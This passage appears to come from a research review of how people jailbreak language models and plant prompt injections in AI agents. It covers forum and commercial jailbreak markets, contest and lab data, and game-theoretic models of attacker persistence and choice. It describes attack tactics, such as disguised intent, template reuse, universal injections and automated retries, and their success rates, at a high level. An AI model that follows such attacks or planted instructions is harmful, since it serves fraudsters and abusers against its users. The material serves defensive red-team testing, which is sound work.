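A delta of 0 means neither group tends to have higher values, and 1 means every value in the first group is higher than every value in the second. The average across 36 comparisons was 0.016. Only three exceeded the study's threshold of 0.15 in either direction, all of them between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The jailbreaks were slightly longer (0.20), with a less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and more compressible text (−0.16). Ignoring ties, a delta of 0.20 means a random message from a successful jailbreak is longer than a random normal one about 60% of the time. All three results may reflect the difference in length, since longer texts tend to repeat more words and compress better.

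The result depends heavily on the definition of a jailbreak. The study mostly compares toxic with non-toxic conversations, so someone who swears at a chatbot and gets sworn at in return counts as a successful jailbreaker, while someone who politely obtains instructions for a weapon may count as having a normal conversation. Creo and colleagues judged conversations by outcome because intent is indeed hard to measure in public data. But hiding a harmful purpose behind harmless wording is one of the more skilful jailbreaking techniques, and the classifier will tend to put such attempts in the normal group, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

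The measures also describe only the finished text, not the effort of finding it. A short, simple prompt can be the only one of 300 attempts that worked, and someone can paste a long template with no effort.

Evidence about typical messages can't establish a ceiling on complexity, because a ceiling concerns the most complex messages. Creo and colleagues also examined the whole distribution of each measure, and none followed a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are unusually common. They take this as a sign of natural limits, but the lognormal distribution, one of the alternatives they tested, also has no maximum.

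Their evidence about change over time comes only from WildChat, because the other datasets had no dates or covered short periods. In WildChat, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly constant, while the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The researchers attribute the drop to a model update. This is decent evidence that the general public didn't respond to a better defence by writing more elaborate prompts, but it covers only one service and doesn't track the people who write templates for others.

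People who share jailbreaks may well have adapted to stronger safeguards. Shen and colleagues found that shared jailbreaks grew longer over 2023, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released more capable models with stronger security. The timing doesn't prove that the releases caused the increase. But the UK AI Security Institute's experts also devised a new attack when they needed one to get past a system's safeguards, so skilled attackers don't seem limited to prompts as simple as ordinary chat messages.

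### Why shared jailbreaks were 1.5 times longer

The two studies' results on prompt length appear to conflict. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as ordinary shared prompts, while Creo and colleagues found only a small difference.

The two studies measured different things. The earlier study looked at texts that people had polished and published for reuse, and that users themselves had labelled as jailbreaks. The later one looked at individual conversation messages, most of which were not written as templates.

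The two statistics can also describe the same data. Suppose that 80% of jailbreaks have the same spread of lengths as ordinary prompts, and the other 20% are all longer than any ordinary prompt, at 3.5 times the average length. The mean length of a jailbreak is then

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3.5 = 1.5$$

times that of an ordinary prompt. Cliff's delta is 0.20, because the first group contributes nothing to it and every prompt in the second group is longer than any ordinary one. The real distributions are surely messier, but an average 1.5 times as high and a "small" effect are compatible if a minority of long templates accounts for most of the difference.

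Most hostile users write ordinary messages, so a defence that handles ordinary messages well will stop many of them. But these users can also paste a template that is far beyond anything they would write themselves. Creo and colleagues warn that laypeople could replicate a sophisticated attack once a researcher published it.

### What has happened to the communities since 2023

One of the main early meeting places was JailbreakChat, a website run by the jailbreaker Alex Albert. Fortune (2023) reported that visitors could add their own jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Albert's newsletter had several thousand followers. The site stopped updating after May 2023.

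By December 2025, the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 users, about 17 times as many as in 2023, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025). Reddit then banned it. WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* (2025) had found people there discussing how to get chatbots to undress women in photographs. Reddit told WIRED that its rules forbid such images, but it cited a rule against breaking the site as the reason for the ban. At about the same time, X changed its rules to make jailbreaking punishable, PiunikaWeb reported.

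The ban removed a large public forum, but people had other places to go. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* cites a 404 Media report about a Telegram group that was jailbreaking Grok, xAI's chatbot. Chat groups are harder for outsiders to study than public forums, so moves to them make the 2023 data harder to update.

Some jailbreaks have become commercial products. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken versions of Claude. Kriminal.ai, a chatbot marketed to criminals, resells jailbroken access to Grok. Todd describes its public pricing page, with five tiers and a checkout that takes cryptocurrency, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. Subscribers to such a service don't need to search for a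 prompt because the seller has already found one.

Other buyers avoid jailbreaking altogether. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus on a hacking forum. Its seller offers an uncensored model that can write malware, as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. This fits Van hamme's argument that malicious users take the easiest route, although we can't tell from one service how many do.

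People can now also earn legitimate money by jailbreaking models, a business Holmes covers in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* for The Information. One person whom Inie and colleagues interviewed admitted he was hoping to be hired for this work. Paid testers normally report new jailbreaks to the client, so some of the best attacks may never reach a public forum.

### What is missing from the public record

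A collection of shared prompts contains almost no failures, because people post what worked, or what they think worked, and others copy the best of it. The 1,405 jailbreaks of 2023 are what remains from an unknown number of attempts, so nobody can use them to calculate a per-attempt success rate or a solve rate, or to tell how many refusals a typical person puts up with before quitting. A tester who treats the popular templates as typical attempts will overestimate the average attacker.

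Conversation logs do include failures. In the full dataset of Creo and colleagues, 110,229 conversations had a toxic user, and the model gave a toxic reply in about 33% of them. But the study treats each conversation separately. If someone failed in five conversations and succeeded in a sixth, these would count as five failures and one success, with nothing linking them to the same search.

The data also omit successful prompts that were kept secret. Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers through a public directory, starting from the 20 with the most members, so a small closed group would not have appeared. They could measure the delay for the prompt family that stayed on Discord, but only because it eventually leaked. The average lag of 23 days likewise describes only prompts that spread.

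Leaving private successes out of collections of shared prompts makes attackers look weaker than they are, while leaving out failures makes them look stronger. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. People who post for attention will also favour funny or shocking examples, which may have little in common with what a fraudster needs.

Hackers' chat logs provide a little evidence about methods that attackers don't post publicly. In August 2026, the security research group Cisco Talos published an analysis of hackers' conversations with AI tools. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or other extensive tricks for getting past the safeguards. More skilled hackers benefited from uses such as automating the search for unknown software flaws, while novices struggled to get beyond building the tools for an attack, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving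 tactics* (2026).

One hacker, whom Cisco took to be a novice or intermediate programmer, used an AI tool to scan 9,180 computers and steal passwords and source code from 54 systems. An attacker can do real damage without being a skilled jailbreaker. The logs may over-represent careless criminals, because careful ones are less likely to leave their chats where a security company can get them. Simple methods also don't prove that an attacker lacks better ones, since even a fully rational attacker has no reason to try anything clever against a model that is easy to jailbreak.

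## How people search when given a fixed target

Researchers who run laboratory studies and contests can log every attempt, including the failures that nobody posts on a forum. The logs show what people try first, how long they keep going and how much they reuse. But the organisers choose the target and the goal, so participants can't switch to an easier chatbot or settle for a different answer. The rules and prizes also affect what people do. Most of the larger datasets come from password games and injection contests, not from jailbreaking.

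### What people try first

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to make GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write a believable fake news story. The researchers classed participants as novices if they had rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below out of 10, and as experts if they had rated it at 6 or above. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, so there were four groups of 23. Participants could try as often as they liked and quit whenever they wanted. Nobody told them whether they had succeeded, and everyone received the same $15 gift card.

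Of the 46 novices, 39 began by entering the forbidden request unchanged, compared with only 11 of the 46 experts. This never worked. Then 21 of the novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these attempts failed too.

An attacker who knew the defence would have skipped the bare request. For someone who doesn't know the defence, it is a more sensible opening than it looks, because asking costs almost nothing. Suppose that a plain request takes 10 seconds and has a 5% chance of working, while a disguised one takes 300 seconds to write and has a 60% chance. An attacker who starts with the plain request, and writes the disguised one only if it fails, expects to spend

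$$10 + 0.95 \times 300 = 295 \text{ seconds}$$

The opposite order takes 300 + 0.4 × 10 = 304 seconds on average. The better first move is the one with the higher chance of success per second of effort, even if that chance is small. Shen and colleagues found that plain requests for political campaign emails sometimes worked on GPT-3.5. The novices' second move is harder to defend, because they left the request almost unchanged after the refusal had shown that the request itself was the problem.

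### Imitation and reuse

Yu and colleagues report that 41 of the 46 experts imitated known jailbreaks to some degree, often copying even the names of the fictional characters. That is 89%, but the paper gives 95.3%, which would fit 41 out of 43, so the researchers may have left three people out of the calculation.

Novices knew fewer prompts to copy, and their ideas were more varied. Some reinvented strategies already in circulation. Others invented a type of excuse missing from the researchers' classification of 448 jailbreaks collected online, and everyone who used it got a detailed answer at least once.

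Still, more experts than novices obtained detailed answers, and some novices failed on every attempt. Copying was therefore a reasonable choice for the individual, even though it produced fewer new ideas. A developer who tests only with experts could miss some of the attacks that novices invent. The comparison is rough because people rated their own expertise, and few rated it 8 or above.

Help from ChatGPT made no significant difference to each person's best answer (p = 0.116), but with 46 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Some people also used the help badly, including nine who simply asked ChatGPT to write a jailbreak, which it refused to do. One person used it far more effectively, passing the target's replies back to ChatGPT so that it could revise the prompt.

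Participants abandoned many prompts that they could have rescued. Yu and colleagues gave 766 of the failed prompts to a program that rewrote each one in up to 100 rounds. It turned 729 of them (95%) into prompts that produced a fake news story. The 37 that still failed were requests of one or two sentences with almost no disguise. However, the program added elements the researchers already knew to be effective, so some rescued prompts may have had little in common with the original idea.

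People reuse their own successes as well as other people's. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants sent emails containing hidden instructions to an AI email assistant. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, but only 208,095 of the emails were distinct. Teams often worked on one level until an attack succeeded, then tried it on the others. An optimiser might also reuse emails, since a model's replies vary between runs and a successful email could score again on another level.

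The organisers then ran a second phase with a blocklist that rejected the earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them. Nobody beat the levels that combined all the defences on GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two target models. This result can't be attributed to the blocklist alone, because the organisers had improved several other defences at the same time.

### How long people keep trying

In Gandalf, an online game made by the security company Lakera, players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues ran a six-level version for five weeks in late 2024 and reported the results in *Gandalf the Red* (2025). They randomly assigned players to different models and chatbot roles and shuffled the order of three middle levels. Without this randomisation, a defence might look strong only because weaker players happened to face it.

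The 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts, about 18 each and just under eight for each level they tried. On average, they solved between one and two levels, depending on the version. Players who reached the final level had already beaten the other five, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat the final one. Most of these players stopped before finding a solution, even though others had shown that one existed.

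Players also tended to set off the filters before getting past them. Pfister and colleagues estimate that locking players out after three blocked prompts would have stopped 75% of the attacks that no single filter caught. This rule would also lock out some innocent users, and it would probably stop fewer attacks once attackers learned it and saved their attempts for less obvious prompts.

A record covering a longer period comes from Crucible, a site where people practise attacking AI systems by solving puzzles. Most of the puzzles involve getting a language model to reveal hidden text. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these puzzles, made over 400 days up to March 2025. The median user made 18 attempts and the mean was 128. One user made 37,698, or 18% of the total, so the mean is a poor guide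 to how many attempts a typical user made.

Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. Much of this difference is due to persistence. The per-attempt rate is also low because one challenge attracted 55,201 attempts, more than a quarter of the total, and only 0.03% of those attempts succeeded. Without that challenge, the per-attempt rate would be about 2.6%. Because the 1.97% figure largely reflects failures on one challenge, it is a poor estimate of a typical person's chance of success per attempt.

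Some 41.1% of users never solved a challenge, though they didn't necessarily give up quickly. Users spent a median of 42 minutes on the challenges they failed and 22 minutes on those they solved, so an attacker who stops after a few attempts may already have put in a fair amount of work.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a small laboratory study, gave 20 people about 45 minutes each to draw harmful output from a language model. They made 82 attempts, or about four each, and 52 succeeded. Each attempt was a whole conversation, with an average of 6.7 turns and as many as 26. Participants rated effort highest among the demands of the task. The success rate was 63% per attempt but would be less than 10% per message. A query budget of four is therefore ambiguous unless the tester specifies whether it counts messages or conversations.

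Contest rules can stretch persistence much further. Among the teams that eventually succeeded in the email contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues counted how many submissions each had made before its first success on a level:

| Defence | Average submissions before first success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that classifies the text of the email | 89 | 426 |
| A detector that reads the model's internal activity | 159 | 519 |
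| A second language model that judges the email | 506 | 948 |

The standard deviations are far larger than the averages, so a few very long searches must be raising the averages. The typical team probably needed far fewer submissions. The averages also leave out every team that gave up. Participants had unusually good reasons to continue, since they knew how the defences worked, received feedback on how far each email had got, and lost nothing by failing.

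Whether stopping after 18 attempts is a mistake depends on how much the attacker values success and how much time and effort another attempt takes. Formal stopping rules make this tradeoff precise. A contestant competing for a cash prize and a Gandalf player with ten minutes to spare can both be right to stop when they do.

### Why so few people automate

Crucible's users could send attempts through a program instead of the chat window, and the site gave them sample code. Mulla and colleagues found that, across all user-challenge pairs, users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used any automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand. The rate was 76.9% when they relied entirely on automation and 63.1% when they combined it with manual work.

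Few people automated their attacks. Users did so in 347 of 6,627 user-challenge pairs, or 5.2%. The paper gives this figure as both the share of users who automated and the share of attacks that used automation, but its data fit neither description. Automation's share of attempts must be much higher, because programs send far more attempts per session. If the 18,944 manual sessions averaged 8.0 attempts, as the paper reports, programs sent roughly 29% of the total. The paper's average of 472.5 attempts per automated session can't apply to all 868 such sessions, because they would then contain nearly twice as many attempts as the whole dataset.

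The difference of about 22 percentage points probably overstates how much automation would help an ordinary user. People who can write a script, and who care enough about a puzzle to do so, are likely to be more skilled and determined than other users. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of skill and determination from the effect of the script.

The way the researchers identified automation also makes the gap between manual and automated attackers harder to interpret. They had no direct record of who used a program, so they inferred it from behaviour. Their initial rules labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and most sessions with ten or fewer as manual. A trained classifier and two language models then examined less obvious cases. Someone who quit after five prompts would therefore normally count as manual, while someone who sent more than 1,000 by hand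 would count as automated, so part of the gap may reflect persistence rather than automation. The rules also create a bias in the other direction, because someone who solved a puzzle in five prompts would normally count as manual too.

Differences between the challenges don't seem to explain the result, because automated approaches had the higher solve rate on 25 of the 30. On many of these, however, only a few people used automation.

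For most users, working by hand may well have been the best choice. Mulla and colleagues point out that there is little reason to script a puzzle that takes five minutes to solve, and successful manual attacks had a median time several times shorter than successful automated ones. Automation is most useful on hard targets, where people tend to lose patience. One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, and the researchers think a person would probably have abandoned that approach after a few dozen failures.

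### How a few people dominate the contests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest run by Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a code file. An attack normally had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its final reply to the user. Participants could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which gave them much more information than most real attackers would have.

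Participants made 271,588 attempts, not counting exact duplicates, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to send an attack for judging, and they sent only about a quarter of their attempts. Of those, 12.8% succeeded.

The 50 most active participants, 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of the activity. The contest's success rates therefore mostly reflect how these 50 people did, and can't be used to predict how an average participant would do, let alone an average member of the public. The comparison between models is more reliable because the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, and most models faced a similar number of people.

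Participants' choice of strategies was only loosely related to how often those strategies worked. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies, and each attempt used about four on average. The most successful strategy worked 4.3% of the time and appeared in roughly 14,000 attempts. The most popular, giving the model a legitimate-sounding reason for the action, worked 3.5% of the time and appeared in nearly 139,000. An optimiser with these figures would have used the most successful one more often, but participants didn't have them and couldn't easily have noticed such a small difference from their own results. The rates also depend on who used each strategy and against which model.

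The choice of target mattered more. The researchers took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants attacks that work on many models would therefore do better to practise on the strongest one available. But a success on Opus 4.5 took about 200 attempts, compared with about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an attacker who only wants a large number of successes would do better to target a weaker model.

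Dziemian and colleagues also looked for universal attacks, which are nearly identical texts that work in several scenarios and on several models, and found five groups of them. The four groups that covered the most scenarios each came from one person, and the broadest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Nine people contributed to the fifth group, which covered only three scenarios. A tester who sampled participants at random could easily have missed all four people behind the broadest attacks.

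*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest that Gray Swan ran in the spring of 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The success rate per attempt, about 3.4%, is close to the 2026 figure, but this is weak evidence that nothing had changed, because the 2025 contest included direct attacks through the chat window and used different scenarios and success criteria.

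In the 2025 contest, participants made every model misbehave in every way the organisers asked for. In the 2026 contest, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Better defences are a likely reason, although the later contest was also much smaller and usually required the attacker to hide what had happened. In both contests, attacks that worked on the more robust models transferred best to other models.

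The $171,800 in prizes for the 2025 contest rewarded the number of successes, speed and being the first to break a model, so a participant who found a working attack had good reason to reuse it on as many targets as possible. Contest results may therefore overstate how much ordinary jailbreakers would reuse an attack after their first success, because a person who wants a single forbidden answer has no such reason.

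### Departures from a best response

The habits in the table differ from those of a fully rational attacker, but several would be reasonable for someone with less information or with the payoffs the organisers had set.

| Departure | Evidence | How prizes and rules may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor first moves | 39 of 46 novices opened with a bare request, which never worked (Yu and colleagues) | Attempts were free and unlimited, so a bad opening cost only a few seconds |
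| Imitation | 41 of 46 experts imitated known jailbreaks (Yu and colleagues); fewer than half of the submissions in the email contest were distinct (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | The laboratory paid a flat fee, with no bonus for originality; in the contest, a successful email could score again on another level |
| Early stopping | Gandalf players sent about eight prompts per level, and few beat the last one (Pfister and colleagues) | Players could leave at any time and lost nothing by doing so |
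| Unused automation | Crucible users automated in 5.2% of user-challenge pairs, despite a higher solve rate (Mulla and colleagues) | Many puzzles were quick to solve by hand, so a script wasn't worth writing |
| Concentrated effort | 50 of 464 participants accounted for about 88% of activity (Dziemian and colleagues); one Crucible challenge took over a quarter of all attempts (Mulla and colleagues) | Cash prizes may keep a few serious competitors going after others leave; on a puzzle site, the hardest challenge may bring the most satisfaction |

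## Models of attackers who do not optimise fully

To predict how attackers would react to a new defence, a tester needs a rule that gives the probability of each next step in a given situation. Knowing that people copy and give up early isn't enough. Economists and psychologists have proposed many such rules. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) notes that psychological experiments support several of them and that there is no consensus on which is closest to real behaviour.

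### Satisficing with a budget

The simplest rule is to keep trying until something works, and to quit after *n* failures. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The attacker's chance of success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

About 2% of attempts on Crucible, the puzzle site, succeeded (*p* = 0.02). At that rate, a user who made the median 18 attempts would have about a 30% chance of at least one success, and a user who made the mean 128 attempts would have about a 92% chance. Users spread their attempts over several puzzles, so these figures only illustrate the formula. If a better defence halved *p* to 0.01, the chances would fall to about 17% and 72%. The defence would nearly halve the success of people who quit early but make much less difference to persistent ones.

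To fit this model, a tester needs each person's full sequence of attempts, including the failures. Someone who quits after 18 failures has shown only that they needed more than 18 attempts. Statisticians call this a censored observation, and leaving such people out makes a defence look weaker than it is. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) handles the problem with survival analysis, counting the strategies an attacker tries before the first success and recording the number as infinite if none works.

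The averages that Pfister and colleagues published for Gandalf, the password game, allow a rough fit. Suppose a player succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and quits with probability *q* after each failure. Winning and losing sessions then have the same average length, *L*. If a share *F* of sessions fail,

$$p=\frac{1-F}{L}$$

On an easy level that used GPT-4o-mini, 38% of sessions failed and the successful ones took 7.1 attempts on average. This implies that each attempt had a *p* ≈ 8.7% chance of success and that players had a *q* ≈ 5.9% chance of quitting after each failure. On a harder level, 88% of sessions failed and the successful ones took 35.4 attempts on average, which gives *p* ≈ 0.3% and *q* ≈ 2.5%. Players seem to have quit less readily on the harder level, perhaps because the less persistent ones had already left the game. But if players improved with practice, their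 successes would come late, and this calculation would make them look more patient than they were. Comparing the lengths of winning and losing sessions in the public log would test this.

Under the satisficing rule, people also stop once they succeed. But Crucible users recorded 4,214 successes across only about 3,230 user-challenge pairs, so nearly 1,000 successes came after the user had already solved the challenge.

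### Why one success rate is not enough

The formula works well for a single target under repeated automated attack. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across all requests fell much more slowly, because a few very hard requests kept failing long after the easy ones had succeeded.

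In each row of the table below, the average chance of success on a first attempt is 2%:

| How the chance varies between requests | Success after 18 attempts | Success after 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 30% | 92% |
| 4% for half of them, zero for the rest | 26% | 50% |
| A smooth spread, with most requests close to zero | 19% | 42% |
| 20% for one in ten, zero for the rest | 10% | 10% |

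A tester who knew only the 2% average could therefore be badly wrong about persistent attackers. The third row uses a Beta distribution, which describes with two numbers, α and β, how a probability varies across a population (here α = 0.2 and β = 9.8). *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models requests this way. The share broken after *N* attempts is

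$$1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where *B* is the Beta function, a standard function in statistics.

This formula implies that every request eventually breaks, which may not be true. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a large share of requests never broke in 100 tries, while others broke almost every time. The researchers had to add a separate group of requests with no chance of success, and the Beta distribution still described the rest poorly. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) keeps the unbroken requests in the data as censored observations and uses a different distribution. It finds that success doesn't follow the simple fixed curve that earlier studies reported. But its model, fitted to at most 100 variations of each request, predicted the results for 10,000 well, so a short test can be enough if the model is right. All this work concerns programs that resample variations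 of a prompt, whereas people's attempts are less independent, which makes extrapolation riskier.

The formula also fails when attackers learn, because *p* then changes from one attempt to the next. It may rise as people work out how a defence behaves or fall as they run out of good ideas. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated attack that refined its prompts step by step achieved 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 at the first step, and by the third step it was adding far fewer. The easiest requests had broken first and left the hard ones behind, so the drop doesn't mean that the attack got worse with practice.

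A similar pattern appears among people. *Persistence and Success in the Attention Economy* (2009) compares YouTube producers willing to fail 100 times with equally persistent lottery players. With a 1% chance per ticket, the lottery players would succeed 63.4% of the time, but the producers would succeed only 22.6% of the time. Producers who had already failed many times were either less talented to begin with or had stopped improving, and we can't tell which from the overall success rate.

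In Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest, by contrast, Dziemian and colleagues found that the share of successful attempts stayed roughly constant throughout. This is weak evidence that each person's *p* is constant, because the figure pools all participants, a few people made most of the attempts, and participants could reuse on one model what had worked on another.

### Quantal response

Satisficing describes when people stop. Quantal response describes what they choose. An attacker picks option *i*, which has payoff *Uᵢ*, with probability

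$$q_i=\frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}$$

The rationality parameter λ sets how closely choices follow payoffs. Suppose a hobbyist knows three templates, with payoffs of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1:

| λ | Best template | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The model predicts that jailbreakers will usually choose good templates and make small mistakes more often than large ones. To fit it, a tester needs a list of the options, the payoff of each, and the number of times people chose each one. The best-fitting λ is the value that makes the observed choices most probable.

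λ has no meaning apart from the units of the payoffs. If the tester scored the templates as 60, 40 and 10, the same behaviour would give λ = 0.05 instead of 5. A value from an airport-security game therefore can't be reused for chatbots.

The predictions also depend on how the tester counts the options. If someone posts a copy of the best template with a few words changed, the model treats it as a fourth option. With λ = 5, the two versions together then attract 82% of choices, compared with 69% for the original alone, even though the copy adds no new technique. This is a problem when applying the model to jailbreaks because the popular ones exist in many near-identical versions.

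Quantal response can't explain participants' choices in Dziemian and colleagues' contest if the payoff is simply the success rate. Participants used the most popular strategy about ten times as often as the one with the highest success rate, whereas for any positive λ the more successful strategy should have been more popular. Participants combined several strategies in each attack, so these weren't strictly separate choices, but a tenfold difference in the opposite direction suggests that they were responding to something other than the success rate.

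### Weighing the defence, reward and penalty

In standard quantal response, people make errors around a correctly calculated expected payoff. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced this calculation with a weighted sum and called the result subjective utility quantal response (SUQR):

$$\hat U_i=w_1x_i+w_2R_i+w_3P_i$$

Here *xᵢ* is the defence coverage (the probability that a guard protects target *i*), *Rᵢ* is the attacker's reward for hitting an unguarded target, and *Pᵢ* is the penalty for hitting a guarded one. The attacker then chooses a target using the quantal response formula, with this sum in place of the payoff.

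The researchers estimated the weights from 33 people playing an online game in which they tried to steal treasure from one of eight guarded targets. The weights were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. They can reverse a prediction. Suppose an attacker has two targets:

| | Coverage | Reward | Penalty | Expected payoff | SUQR sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 0.5 | 8 | −2 | 3.0 | −2.27 |
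| Target B | 0.3 | 4 | −2 | 2.2 | −1.78 |

A fully rational attacker would choose A. Standard quantal response, with the λ of 0.76 that earlier research estimated for this game, gives A a probability of 65%. SUQR gives B a probability of 62%, because guards deterred players more than the expected payoff justified.

Nguyen and colleagues tested both models on people's choices in 100 more versions of the game. SUQR's predictions were statistically compatible with the choices in 51% of them, compared with 8% for standard quantal response. A variant of SUQR with five weights did slightly worse than SUQR, at 44%.

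For a jailbreaker, the targets might be different chatbots or forbidden subjects. Coverage would be the chance that the safeguards block the request, the reward would be the value of the answer, and the penalty would be the loss of an account. The model would predict that people avoid heavily defended subjects even when the answer is valuable enough to justify the effort. However, players in the treasure game could see the coverage of every target, while a jailbreaker has to guess it. A tester would therefore need to measure how strong attackers believe the safeguards are, as well as their actual strength.

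### Thinking a few steps ahead

Level-k reasoning describes people who try to outguess an opponent but stop after a few steps. A level-0 player follows some naive rule, and each higher-level player chooses the best response to an opponent one level below. Suppose a level-0 attacker types the forbidden request unchanged. A level-1 developer blocks plain requests, so a level-2 attacker uses a popular template. A level-3 developer blocks popular templates, so a level-4 attacker rewrites one.

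Cognitive hierarchy is a variant in which each player expects a mixture of opponents from all the lower levels. Modellers often assume that the share of people at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts:

$$f(k)=\frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

where τ is the average number of steps. With τ = 1.5, about 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3. Only about 7% think further ahead.

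Some jailbreakers clearly reason about the developer, such as the Discord users who asked others not to post a prompt publicly. But level-k models how people guess what an opponent will do, and a jailbreaker can read the refusal and try something else. The best data for testing the model would be people's first prompts against a defence they haven't seen. In the fake-news study by Yu and colleagues, most novices opened with the bare request and most experts didn't. This fits a difference in levels, but it fits equally well with novices thinking a plain request was worth trying because it took only a few seconds. The modeller also has to decide what counts as level 0, and every later prediction depends on that choice.

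### Misjudging risks

Prospect theory describes how people perceive probabilities and outcomes. They judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as what they have now, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. With the parameter values that Żychowski and Mańdziuk use, a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. A jailbreaker who values their account as much as the answer would then need much better than even odds of success before risking a ban.

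The theory also gives each probability *p* a weight, for example

$$f(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.64, a 2% chance gets a weight of about 8% and a 90% chance about 80%. People who overweight small chances like this are likely to keep attacking a strong defence for longer than is sensible.

In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, Dehghani Abbasi, Short and colleagues had people play a simulated crime game, collecting rewards at metro stations while avoiding patrols, and compared ten models of their choices. Allowing for distorted probabilities improved the predictions, but players underweighted small probabilities and overweighted large ones, the reverse of the usual assumption. If jailbreakers do the same, they will give up too early on attacks that are unlikely to work. The usual parameter values need to be checked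 on attackers before testers use them.

Ordinary jailbreaking logs may not be enough to estimate probability weights, because nobody tells a jailbreaker that a template has, for example, a 2% chance of working. A researcher could estimate the weights in an experiment that states the odds, but people often behave differently when they have to learn the odds from experience.

### Remembering what worked

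Instance-based learning is a model of choice from experience. The attacker remembers past attempts and their results, and values each option *j* by a weighted average of the results that come to mind:

$$V_j=\sum_i p_{ij}x_{ij}$$

where *xᵢⱼ* is a remembered result and *pᵢⱼ* is the probability of recalling it. Recent and frequent results are easier to recall. The attacker then picks the option with the highest value.

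Suppose a template worked five attempts ago and failed on the last attempt. If a memory's strength is inversely proportional to the square root of its age, and nothing else affects recall, the success has a strength of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 and the failure a strength of 1. Weighting the two results by these strengths gives the template a value of 0.45/1.45 ≈ 0.31, although it has worked half the time. The model therefore predicts that jailbreakers drop a good template too quickly after a refusal, since a chatbot's replies vary and the same prompt might work on the next try.

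*Modeling Human Behavior Part II* (2022), a survey, describes an instance-based model that reproduced people's preferences for attacking different systems in a simulated cyberattack. Dehghani Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues (*Adversaries Wising Up*) compared this model with others in a second metro experiment. They fitted each model to 70% of the players and used it to predict the choices of the rest. Typical errors in the predicted probabilities were 0.25 for quantal response, 0.24 for SUQR and 0.23 for instance-based learning, which are too close to justify preferring one model to another. The estimated rate of forgetting also ranged from 0.01 to 2.71 between groups of players, so the experiment provided little evidence about how players' memory worked.

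To fit the model to jailbreakers, a researcher would need a record of every attempt, in order, with its result. Even then, the model can only estimate values for options that the attacker has already tried or that resemble them, so it needs a separate rule for generating new ideas.

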